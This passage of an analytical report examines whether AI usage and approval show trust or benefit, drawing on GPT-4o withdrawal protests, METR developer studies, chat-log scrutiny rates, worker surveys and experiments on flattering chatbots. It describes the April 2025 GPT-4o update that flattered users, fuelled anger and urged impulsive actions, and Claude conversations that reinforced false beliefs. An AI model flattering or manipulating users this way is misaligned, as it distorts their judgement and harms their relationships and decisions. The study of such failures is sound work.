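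Alternatives to GPT-4o were the main subject of only 2.3 percent of the posts that Wu could classify, and Lai found relatively few stories of moving to another company. Lai attributes this to users feeling unable to leave, partly because ChatGPT was central to their work and studies, and partly because they thought their companion existed only in GPT-4o, as in one user's comment that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

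This may be true of the people who posted, but their posts can't show that few users left. Someone who moved to Gemini in August and was happy there had little reason to keep posting under a hashtag about saving GPT-4o. The posters were also a small group. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's 6,270 accounts averaged almost ten posts each.

Stored data can't explain much of the distress, because OpenAI moved users' existing conversations and projects to newer models. The user who missed Rui was distressed because no other model was worth much to her, which in the rule means a low v(rival) rather than a high s. Her attachment probably grew out of months of conversation, much like the loyalty that Dubé and colleagues found for orange juice. No outside constraint held her to GPT-4o, so she wasn't captive.

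OpenAI's reversal in August resembles a temporary discount, because users had to try GPT-5 for a few days and then some of them could choose again. Those who went back to GPT-4o had already gone through the disruption of changing models, so their return suggests that they preferred it. Those who stayed with GPT-5 may have come to like it, or may never have opened the model menu. It would be informative to compare how heavily each group had used GPT-4o before August, and OpenAI presumably has the records to do so.

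### Developers who would not work without AI

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered a similar unwillingness to give up AI while trying to measure how it affects developers' speed. In early 2025 it had found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19 percent longer to complete tasks, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. It began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

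By February 2026 METR (2026) considered the results unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Others left tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned that way.

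This behaviour hides the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the rest. Over all ten, AI saves 20 percent of her time. If she keeps those four out of the experiment, the experiment will show no saving.

The new estimated time savings were 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks that the true saving was probably larger but that the missing tasks and people were a minority.

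A participant in the first experiment wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they too had held back tasks that seemed especially important or daunting to do without AI. This makes the 19 percent slowdown less certain. It also means at least one developer was avoiding unaided work when, by METR's estimate, AI was slowing people down on average.

METR paid $150 an hour in the first experiment and $50 in the second, so some developers may have found the pay too low. METR thinks the main cause was that developers now expected AI to help more. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. An extra $50 an hour for those 18 hours was evidently not enough. That seems a reasonable decision for a skilled programmer with other things to do, and it doesn't require any special dependence on AI.

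Another participant compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Past use seems to matter here too, because the walk is the same length as before but feels worse to someone who has stopped walking. If months of using AI make unaided work feel harder, or actually make people worse at it, then using AI creates its own switching cost.

METR's experiment can't separate this from liking a useful tool. Comparing heavy users of AI with developers who rarely use it would not help much, because people who like AI less use it less. A better experiment would give randomly chosen developers free access to AI for three months, then offer those developers and a group without that access the same tasks to do without AI. If the developers who had been given access demanded higher pay for the tasks, the difference would be due to having used AI.

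### Missing a tool and trusting it

People who protest, evade a ban or turn down paid work to keep using a tool show that they prefer it to their alternative. That preference depends on the alternative as much as on the tool. A villager whose only bus is late every other day will be upset if the company cancels it, while a city resident with complete confidence in a bus line may hardly notice its closure if the underground runs along the same street.

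People may be unhappy to lose an AI tool whether or not they trust it, so we can't infer trust from their unhappiness. A developer in METR's study may have refused to work without AI even though she tests every line it writes, like the programmer in the earlier examples. An Italian beginner may have missed ChatGPT because he believed everything it told him.

Some of the people who protested for GPT-4o did write about trust, and one called the model "continuity, trust, and healing". They may well have trusted it to be kind, but that doesn't mean they trusted it to be accurate, and a model can be better at one than the other. Wu recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. A user could find such a model comforting while knowing that its praise of her poems was worthless.

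The clerk would also miss his tool if his quota stayed the same, but he might be delighted if his employer dropped both the tool and the quota.

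## Records of how people check and correct AI in daily use

Bans and model withdrawals are rare, but AI companies record every day how people respond to the answers they get, and employers who run AI tools often hold similar records. These records capture behaviour during real tasks, without questionnaires. Most of it is evidence about whether a person trusted a particular answer, and hardly any is about whether they wanted to use AI in the first place.

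### What providers and employers can see

A provider sees the messages and clicks in its own product. An employer may also see what happens later, such as whether code a programmer accepted in March is still in use in April.

| Trace | Possible causes | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a source or confirmation | She doubts the answer, or needs a reference to cite | Trust in that answer |
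| Disputes the answer | She knows better, or wants to see if the AI backs down | Trust in that answer |
| Rephrases the question | The answer was poor, or her first wording was | Trust, weakly |
| Edits the output before accepting it | It had mistakes, or wasn't in her style | Trust in the output as it stood |
| Undoes a change later | She found a fault, or the plan changed | Trust, after the event |
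| Abandons the session | She had what she needed, or gave up | Nothing, without more information |
| Hands over some tasks and keeps others back | She trusts the AI with some tasks only, or enjoys doing the rest | Trust by task, and endorsement if she is free to choose |
| Uses the AI less once an order or quota ends | The order was keeping her there, or the work dried up | Captivity |

Only the last row bears directly on captivity, and an employer can observe it only by relaxing the order.

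The tasks people choose to give an AI would be good evidence of endorsement if a provider could also see the tasks they keep for themselves. A provider sees a lawyer's request for a summary of one contract, but not the contract she decided to read herself. Her employer might find that second contract in its files, but would still have to ask her why she didn't give it to the AI.

### How often people question a chatbot

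In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) measured how people respond to chatbot answers in two collections of real conversations. ShareChat contains conversations that users made public, and the study used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to have collected. Both samples were in English, and the latest conversations were from 2025.

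The researchers paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 pairs from 98,007 conversations. A language model then classified the replies. For example, if an assistant says that applications close on Friday, a user who asks for the source is checking, one who replies that the notice gives Monday as the deadline is challenging, and one who just asks how to fill in the form is accepting. The model excluded replies that did not engage with a checkable claim or recommendation, which left 368,644 pairs.

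Biswas and Lin group checking and challenging as "scrutiny". They found it in 28.7 percent of the remaining pairs (30.3 percent in ShareChat and 25.2 percent in WildChat).

In samples of the model's labels, a human reviewer agreed with 89 percent of those for checking and 92 percent of those for challenging. Nobody measured how many cases the model had missed, so the true rate of scrutiny could be higher or lower. The rate also covers only answers that got a reply, so it leaves out people who read an answer and left, whether because the answer was bad or because they were satisfied.

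People were more likely to check answers with certain features. In the table below, 1.10 means that the odds of people checking an answer rather than accepting it were 10 percent higher when it had that feature. The figures are adjusted for topic, answer length and other differences.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Appeals to research, experts or another authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
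| Suggests that the user verify it | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Contains a disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Contains a web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refuses some or all of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |

The row for web addresses comes from a model with coarser adjustments, because so few answers contained one. Those answers probably drew more scrutiny because assistants give links for the kinds of question that people were going to check anyway, or because a link lets the user find the mistake. This is a problem for treating scrutiny as a measure of distrust, which would imply that giving people a source makes them trust an answer less.

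Most users had little to check. Only 1.33 percent of answers contained a web address, although the saved records may lack links that users saw on screen. While 31.9 percent appealed to some authority, that figure is probably too high, because only about two-thirds of the detected appeals in a small audit were real. Still, some people who accepted an answer without asking a question may have done so because checking it would have taken too long.

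The task predicted scrutiny slightly better than the wording of the answer did. Biswas and Lin scored predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the answer's wording scored 0.551, and those based on the task (the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation) scored 0.592. Both scores are too low to be much use for identifying which users are about to object.

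### Suspicious people or difficult conversations?

In a tenth of the 18,847 conversations with at least five usable exchanges, the user questioned or disputed about 71 percent of the answers or more. This group included 14 percent of the conversations about technical help, compared with 5.2 percent of those about writing.

A user who had just questioned an answer was also 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one. Most of this association disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation. Their estimates then ranged from 2.9 points less likely to 7.6 points more likely, depending on the method and the length of the conversations. Most of the repetition occurred because some conversations were more contentious throughout, which a company could easily mistake for trust lost after a bad answer.

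The study tracks conversations rather than people, so a contentious conversation may reflect a suspicious user or just a problem that is hard to fix, such as a faulty printer. To tell these apart, a provider would have to follow the same person across different tasks. It could do that using its own account records, but this would reduce users' privacy.

Biswas and Lin warn that such records leave people's "private beliefs and subsequent decisions largely unobserved". The programmer from the earlier examples might test an answer in another window, find that it works and ask for the next feature. The clerk might paste an answer he doubts straight into an application and ask for the next answer, and his reply would count as accepting just as the programmer's would.

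Some British business leaders check one company's AI with another's, according to research by the market research company GWI reported in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026). In the same research, 56 percent had made a major decision based on an AI insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading. The first provider's logs don't show the check, and doubts about its product can raise the second provider's usage figures.

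### Accepting, editing and undoing

Coding assistants leave more detailed records than chatbots because the work stays on a computer. An employer can log whether a developer accepted a suggestion, how much of it she rewrote and whether anyone later removed it. Here are invented figures for two developers who each received 100 suggestions.

| | Developer who tests everything | Developer with a deadline |
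|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Accepted, then edited | 35 | 5 |
| Accepted, then undone | 10 | 10 |
| Still there unchanged after a month | 35 | 65 |

Two developers each accept 80 percent of their AI tools' suggestions, but the second leaves more of the accepted suggestions unchanged. She seems to have a better tool or to trust it more, though she may only have had less time to check its work.

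In programming, acceptance is a particularly poor measure of trust because developers often accept AI-written code before they check it. Most of the programmers surveyed in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* said they ran AI-written code to see what it did, and developers usually have to put a suggestion into their project before they can run it. Accepting it may mean only that they thought the code was worth testing.

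Edits are hard to interpret too, because renaming a variable to suit the house style and repairing a security hole might each change one line. Researchers could learn more about the quality of the tool by sorting edits according to what they fixed than by counting changed lines.

Reverted code changes are useful evidence because somebody made the effort to remove the code. But somebody has to notice the fault first. Human review became rarer at the company that He and colleagues studied, so the steady rate of reverts there is only weak evidence that the code was fine.

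How people supervise a tool may also change with experience. Suppose a new user of a coding agent approves every step by hand. Six months later, she has learned where the agent tends to fail, so she lets it run, watches for those failures, and interrupts only when she sees it going wrong. An analyst would mistake this change for almost complete trust if he counted only her approvals, or for a decline in trust if he counted only her interruptions.

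### What people say about their own checking

*'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (Cawley, October 2026) claims in its headline that barely any workers verify what AI tells them. The headline does not identify who ran the research or what counted as verifying, so it is a poor benchmark. Surveys with known sponsors report less extreme results, and they disagree with one another.

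The *AI Oversight Gap Report*, from Resume Now, a company that sells help with writing CVs, is based on responses from more than 1,000 employed American adults, 35 percent of whom said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 66 percent of employees had used AI output in their work without evaluating it. Both figures could be accurate, because the 66 percent includes anyone who had done so even once, while the 35 percent describes what people usually do.

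Students appear to check AI output less carefully, or to be more candid about how often they check. In Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content*, 15 percent said they always checked and 19 percent said they rarely or never did, though 85 percent of those who used AI had found problems in its work.

Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) reports a survey of more than 400 engineering professionals and students by Omni Calculator, which makes online calculators. Nearly nine in ten said they verified AI output before relying on it. Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster* describes a survey of 1,000 British decision-makers for UnlikelyAI, an AI vendor. Ninety-nine percent said they spent at least some time each week checking AI output, though for some that meant only a quick look. Omni Calculator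 and UnlikelyAI may both benefit from a finding that ordinary AI tools need a lot of checking.

These survey results can't be compared directly with the 28.7 percent scrutiny rate, because the surveys count people and the scrutiny rate counts answers. If nine in ten people each questioned three in ten answers, the scrutiny rate would be 27 percent, yet nine in ten people could still truthfully say they check. Much of the checking people describe also happens outside the conversation, where the logs don't record it. People may also exaggerate how much they check, since few like to admit carelessness, but we can't tell by how much from the gap between the surveys and the logs.

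### Little checking

Resume Now reports its 35 percent under the heading "Too much trust in AI-generated content", which is probably right for some of those workers. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) describes a survey by the workplace research company Charter of 5,002 American office workers who use AI. About a third of the executives said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, twice the share among non-managers. People who trust AI that much have little reason to check it, although, as Peck points out, the survey did not measure whether they followed its advice.

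Other workers skip the check without trusting the output. Fair Play Talks, a workplace news site, reported a survey in which 43 percent of workers had knowingly submitted AI-generated content they suspected might contain errors or made-up information. In a log, each of those submissions could look like a confident acceptance. Connext Global (2026) found that only 17 percent of American adults who use AI at work call it reliable without human oversight. If the same people had answered both that survey and Resume Now's, at least 18 percent of them would routinely pass on output they didn't consider reliable on its own.

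Lack of time is one likely reason people don't check AI output closely. Victoria University of Wellington's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026) describes the pressure on people whose job is to review AI output, under a heading about working faster with fewer people. A reviewer with 200 documents and one afternoon can't read them all closely, whether or not she trusts the AI that wrote them.

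A worker who accepts AI output without checking it may not care whether it is right. In SHRM's survey, 44 percent of workers who used AI called their own output "AI slop". Some were perhaps joking about rough drafts, but someone who considers her weekly report slop and suspects that nobody reads it has no reason to look for mistakes. If she never wanted to use AI for the report, accepting its output unchecked is closer to reluctant reliance than to trust.

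The person who submits the work may also leave the checking to somebody else. In the survey Fair Play Talks reported, 77 percent of respondents said AI-generated work took longer to review than work by people. The user's log would record her quick acceptance but not the time her colleague spent correcting the result.

### Much checking

Frequent checking is a sign of distrust in some people, but it may also be a skill. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, an article in The Conversation by University of Melbourne researchers, reports their finding that people with more training and knowledge of AI engaged with it more critically and made fewer errors. A company that trained its staff well could therefore see them challenge AI output more often in its logs and mistake this for a loss of confidence.

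Checking can also be compulsory. Pilots, for example, must cross-check an autopilot. Victoria University of Wellington notes that organisations require a person to review AI output for legal and reputational reasons.

In the UnlikelyAI survey, 20 percent of the decision-makers mentioned redoing some or all of a task by hand to verify the output, and 18 percent mentioned ignoring the output entirely. These figures are more informative than the 99 percent. Someone who does the whole task herself and then compares the answers gets a second opinion, which is worth having for a tax return. Doing this for routine letters saves her no work, so if she continues for months, she probably has some reason for using the tool other than its quality.

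### Stakes, time and choice

An employer can rule out some explanations by observing how behaviour changes when conditions change. The laboratory studies of monitoring suggested that checking depends on stakes, workload and rules. The table extends that idea to endorsement and captivity, but its predictions will not hold for every individual.

| Why she checks little or much | If she gets more time | If mistakes become more serious | If use becomes optional |
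|---|---|---|---|
| Little, because she trusts the tool | Still checks little | Checks a little more | Keeps using it |
| Little, because she is in a hurry | Checks more | Checks more if she can find the time | Could keep it or drop it |
| Little, because she doesn't care about the work | Still checks little | Checks more if she would get the blame | Probably stops |
| Much, because she distrusts it and would rather work without it | Keeps checking | Checks more, or does the task herself | Probably stops |
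| Much, because she is careful and glad to have it | Keeps checking | Checks more | Keeps using and checking it |

Giving users more time separates those who skip checks because they are rushed from those who skip them because they trust the tool. It doesn't separate careful users from reluctant ones, because both keep checking. Only the last column separates these two groups, and it also separates users who trust the tool from users who don't care about their work, whose logs might otherwise be identical.

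An insurer's staff might open the evidence behind 20 percent of AI-written claim summaries in busy weeks and 60 percent in quiet weeks, for claims of similar size. Trust is unlikely to change with workload, so haste probably explains the difference. Haste would then account for half of the unchecked summaries in busy weeks, since 80 percent go unchecked in those weeks and 40 percent go unchecked even in quiet ones. If the insurer then makes the tool optional for a random half of the staff and nearly all of them keep using it, their heavy checking in quiet weeks suggests they were being careful. If half of them stop, the earlier usage figures included many people who used the tool only because they had to, and the insurer could ask them whether they had minded.

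Records from high-stakes work need careful interpretation because the stakes affect who uses AI as well as how they use it. The engineers who check nearly everything may have kept their most dangerous calculations away from AI altogether. A log of the work they did give it would then make them seem more trusting than they are.

Providers usually know less than employers about all of this. A provider can guess the task from the conversation and see whether an account belongs to a company, but a company account may belong to an enthusiast who asked for it. If a user also pays for the same product at home, that is better evidence that they like it. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) draws on trillions of anonymised signals from the company's office software and a survey of 20,000 workers who use AI. However, the signals presumably can't be matched to a particular worker's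 answers, which would be necessary to learn whether people who rarely check trust the AI or are in a hurry.

### The privacy cost

Studying attitudes in logs means processing conversations that people did not write for that purpose and that can be sensitive. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* describes a poll of 6,500 people in seven countries, in which 43 percent of AI users said they shared sensitive workplace information with AI tools. A search of the logs for signs of doubt would process that information too.

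An employee's inferred attitude toward AI is itself sensitive, because a list of employees who seem to resent the company's AI tool would identify dissenters. Coinbase has already dismissed engineers for not adopting such tools.

If an employer listed everyone who rarely checks an AI tool's output as a reluctant user, the list would be mostly wrong. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 employees use the tool reluctantly and 800 willingly, and that 70 percent of the reluctant users and 60 percent of the willing ones rarely check its output. The list would include 140 reluctant users and 480 willing ones. Only 23 percent of the people on it would be reluctant, barely more than the 20 percent among all staff.

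Staff who learned of the list would probably change their behaviour, as the freelancers in Almog's study did when an evaluator could see how often they took an AI's advice. If employees thought questioning the AI made them look disloyal, they might stop asking it for sources. The employer would then lose an accurate record and some useful checks.

Biswas and Lin analysed conversations in aggregate, without trying to identify anyone or build profiles of individual vulnerability. An employer who wants to know how many staff rely on AI reluctantly can do the same, because comparing departments or randomly chosen groups doesn't require judging any one person.

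## Why even willing use does not prove alignment with users

If a company removed every constraint on its users and nearly all of them stayed, it would have good evidence that they were not captive. Many people would also conclude that the system is aligned with its users, meaning that it serves their interests, but that conclusion depends on four premises.

1. Many people use the system.
2. They use it freely.
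3. People who use a system freely approve of it.
4. A system that people approve of serves their interests.

Usage figures show only that many people use the system. The clerk from the earlier examples does not use his tool freely, so the argument from willing use doesn't apply to him. Collective traps are less clear-cut. Nobody ordered the parents in Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues' experiments to pay for AI, yet many would have paid for a product that they wanted schools to ban. Competition from other families may have left these parents without a free choice. Even if they chose freely, they didn't approve of the product, so their willingness to pay doesn't show that it serves them.

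To test the claim that users' approval of an AI system shows it benefits them, we need users who are free to leave and happy with the system. Cases where users cannot leave do not affect that claim.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it more sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter and agree with people whether or not they deserve it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

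Users' ratings had helped produce the flattery. In this kind of training, a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the main training signal gives a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings count for 20 percent of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.66 to 0.56. If they count for 50 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.65 to 0.60. Giving ratings more weight can therefore make training favour flattery even when users' tastes haven't changed.

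User approval misled OpenAI again before the release. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and released the model because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

A company has little reason to invent such a mistake, so the account is credible. But OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment, and it gave no figures from the trial and no comparison with a model trained without the ratings, so we can't tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it recognised the problem, two days after the release. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. That explanation is consistent with feedback's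 role in both training and monitoring, because people can enjoy a compliment in one conversation and tire of compliments within days.

### Experiments on flattery and trust

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how flattery affects people's judgement. In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds. Half of the chats used a version that endorsed the person's actions, and the rest used one that disapproved of them.

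People who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. In an earlier version of the paper (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), participants called the flattering AI "objective" and "fair" about as often as the non-flattering one.

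This doesn't quite show that people preferred the AI that served them worse. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever the facts, so someone who had behaved well in a quarrel got better advice from the version told to justify her actions. There was also no neutral version, so people may have been avoiding condemnation rather than seeking praise.

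Two further experiments by Cheng and colleagues, with 1,605 people, partly deal with the first problem. Participants imagined themselves in disputes where users of the forum Reddit had judged the person in their position to be at fault, a verdict that may be wrong but is independent of the AI. Those who read a flattering reply still felt more in the right than the others did. In letters to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had read flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the other participants.

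*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added the missing neutral version. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, on topics the researchers chose because the person had done or was considering something possibly unwise.

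People who used the sycophantic AI found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterward than people who used the neutral one. They also became less satisfied with their real social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70. That difference is small, it was not one of the study's main outcomes, and the time people spent with others did not change. Still, it is a possible harm that a rating given after a pleasant chat would not show.

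In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, without labels, and choose one to continue with. People chose the sycophantic AI 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. They apparently knew what they were choosing, and feeling understood is a real benefit. A company would be mistaken only if it treated their choice as proof that the advice was good.

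### What Claude's users liked and regretted

Real conversations can have more serious consequences than experiments allow. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might weaken users' judgement. They call a conversation disempowering if it moves a user towards false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that go against their values.

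A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. For example, an AI might confirm a user's belief that spies are following her, judge whether her partner is "toxic", or write every message she sends to a man she is dating. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common severe potential was for false beliefs, found in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

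The ratings come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up, compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgement that was not her own | Substantially lower |
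| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | Substantially lower |

Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern of high ratings within every subject area. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that people rate an AI more generously when it discusses their relationships than when it breaks their code.

In some of the December conversations, users came back after acting on the advice. About 50 of them had sent partners, exes or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it. An AI-written summary of these cases includes the quotations "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which are illustrative rather than verbatim.

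The study examined single conversations and did not follow anyone over time, so it can't show that people liked the advice, followed it and then changed their minds. The researchers also used regret as one sign that someone had acted against her values, so the low ratings in that group partly reflect how it was selected. Someone who sent Claude's draft and was delighted with the result would not have been included.

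The high ratings from people who had adopted false beliefs are more troubling, and the concern doesn't depend on users feeling regret. Most users in the corresponding December cases still expressed those beliefs, and some had ended relationships or lost money. A person who thanks an AI for exposing a nonexistent conspiracy is a willing and satisfied user, but is worse off.

How often this happens is uncertain. Another Claude model judged the conversations, and more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. That is a lenient standard, since one level separates "mild" from "moderate", where the researchers started counting. People who click a rating button may also differ from those who don't.

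A lab does not have to train its AI to produce such conversations, even when they get high ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores responses during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. On 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering responses, picking the responses that the model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering ones were.

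### Why approval still counts for something

This does not show that people who like a flattering AI are usually worse off for using it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,510 Americans ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger or estimating a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to an AI for about three minutes.

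The AI was sycophantic, in that 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning. Even so, it narrowed the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions by about a fifth. Accuracy also improved slightly on the questions with correct answers. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82.3 percent expected the gap to widen.

Participants' approval also shifted slightly in the right direction. A version with stronger instructions to flatter did not narrow the gap, and participants found it slightly less useful and enjoyable. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could easily be due to chance. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others did, perhaps because they had learned to discount the flattery.

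These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a flattering AI with a disapproving one rather than with no AI. People also have more reason to want to be right about a quarrel with a friend than about a tax estimate. Flattering advice can be better than no advice but worse than frank advice, and users who have never had frank advice may be sincerely grateful for flattering advice.

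If someone keeps paying for a tool after a year, knowing its faults, that is some evidence that it helps her, because she knows her goals, her budget and how her work turned out, and an outsider usually doesn't. The 249 researchers' failed predictions suggest that experts can also be wrong about what harms users.

Discounting a user's approval can become paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a study of online discussions about ChatGPT's flattery, quotes a user who defended another's reliance on it by saying that validation had brought "real positive outcomes for her mental health and life". An analyst would need to know something about the woman's life, as well as the model's tone, before dismissing this as a symptom of flattery. If analysts count happy users as deceived and unhappy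 ones as harmed, no user can provide evidence in a product's favour.

Sharma and colleagues argue that people must discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its own values for theirs, "however well-intentioned", risks disempowering them. But they don't regard deference as harmful in itself, and they accept that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

The objection is a stronger argument against taking a product away from people who like it than against doubting what their approval proves. A doctor can doubt that a patient's enthusiasm for a remedy shows that it works and still let her take it. To discount users' approval fairly, a critic should be able to name a mistake that the users would recognise, such as believing something false or missing a hidden drawback.

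### Unhappy users of a good system

Reluctant use does not prove that a system is misaligned, either. The clerk resents a tool he considers unreliable, but he could be wrong about the tool, or he could really resent the quota. If his employer kept the tool but lowered the quota, and his resentment disappeared, the quota would be the problem. In a collective trap, the market may cause the reluctance even if the AI does exactly what its users ask.

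The company behind a system can still share the blame, for instance if it makes leaving needlessly hard. That would be a fault in its business practices, and a company could have it even if its model gives excellent answers.

Users' dislike of an AI's answers does not prove that it serves them badly either. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary AI model with the same model instructed to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pressing it to accept wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9 percent of the time and the ordinary one 59.6 percent. Yet when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions, the accuracy-first version received lower average ratings than the ordinary one for both satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and trust (3.73 against 4.26).

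In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails with an AI's feedback, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions of the AI. The emails were simple, which left little room for better feedback to improve them. People may have disliked the accurate version's manner rather than its accuracy, since the instructions changed both. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in a separate test, so nobody in the experiments knowingly preferred a wrong answer. But a company that saw only the ratings would have had reason to drop the version that was better at keeping to true answers.

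### What approval has to survive

Approval is better evidence of benefit if it survives knowledge of the system's errors, time to reflect and a real alternative.

People can't object to an AI's mistakes if they haven't noticed them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that if an AI selects examples that fit what a person already believes, even a perfectly rational person becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth. In the paper's experiment, people became more confident after working with an ordinary GPT model.

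People can recognise flattery when asked to look for it. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants' sycophancy ratings for strongly and weakly flattering chatbots differed by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large gap. A researcher could therefore show users which answers were wrong or slanted and then ask whether they still approve. The programmer from the earlier examples has already passed this test, because she knows her assistant is often wrong and still wants to keep it.

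Time to reflect has to be long enough for users to see the consequences of the AI's help. A user who rates a draft message before sending it is judging the prose, and it may be a week before she can judge how the message affected her friendship. More conversations alone may not help. Over the three weeks of Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic AI. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which heavier voluntary use was associated with greater loneliness and emotional dependence. Lonely people may use chatbots more, but the result is still a reason not to treat frequent return visits as a sign that users are doing well.

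A real alternative is one that the person has tried and could realistically choose. The 500 people who sampled three styles of AI had alternatives, but they had only three exchanges with each and no chance to see how the advice turned out. Their choice is good evidence of what they enjoyed but weak evidence of what helped them. The clerk would have a real alternative only if he could manage his workload without the tool, and a freelancer in a collective trap would have one only if rivals gave up AI too.

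## Measures that labs and employers could adopt

An AI lab can make its product easier to leave and see who stays, and an employer can let some of its staff stop using a tool and see who continues. Both would learn more about willing use this way than from counting users, though they may have reasons to prefer the count.

### Stated aims and published figures

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company cares more about whether people leave having done what they "came for". It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because it thinks returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". But the clerk from the earlier examples also returns to his tool every working day. OpenAI expects people to subscribe for a long time if ChatGPT really helps them. That may be true, but a long subscription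 doesn't show that ChatGPT really helps the subscriber.

In *Claude is a space to think*, a February 2026 explanation of why its assistant Claude carries no advertising, Anthropic says that how long people spend with Claude and how often they return do not necessarily reflect how much it helps them. The most useful conversation may be a short one that needs no follow-up.

Both companies have money at stake in these statements. Anthropic earns its revenue from enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions, so it can do without advertisers. But employers who buy enterprise contracts may order their staff to use the product. Refusing advertisements removes one reason to keep people chatting, but it gives Anthropic no new reason to find out whether those staff are willing. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises not to optimise for time spent, and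 also announces plans to test advertisements on the free and cheapest paid plans. Outsiders can't check that promise without seeing what the company rewards internally.

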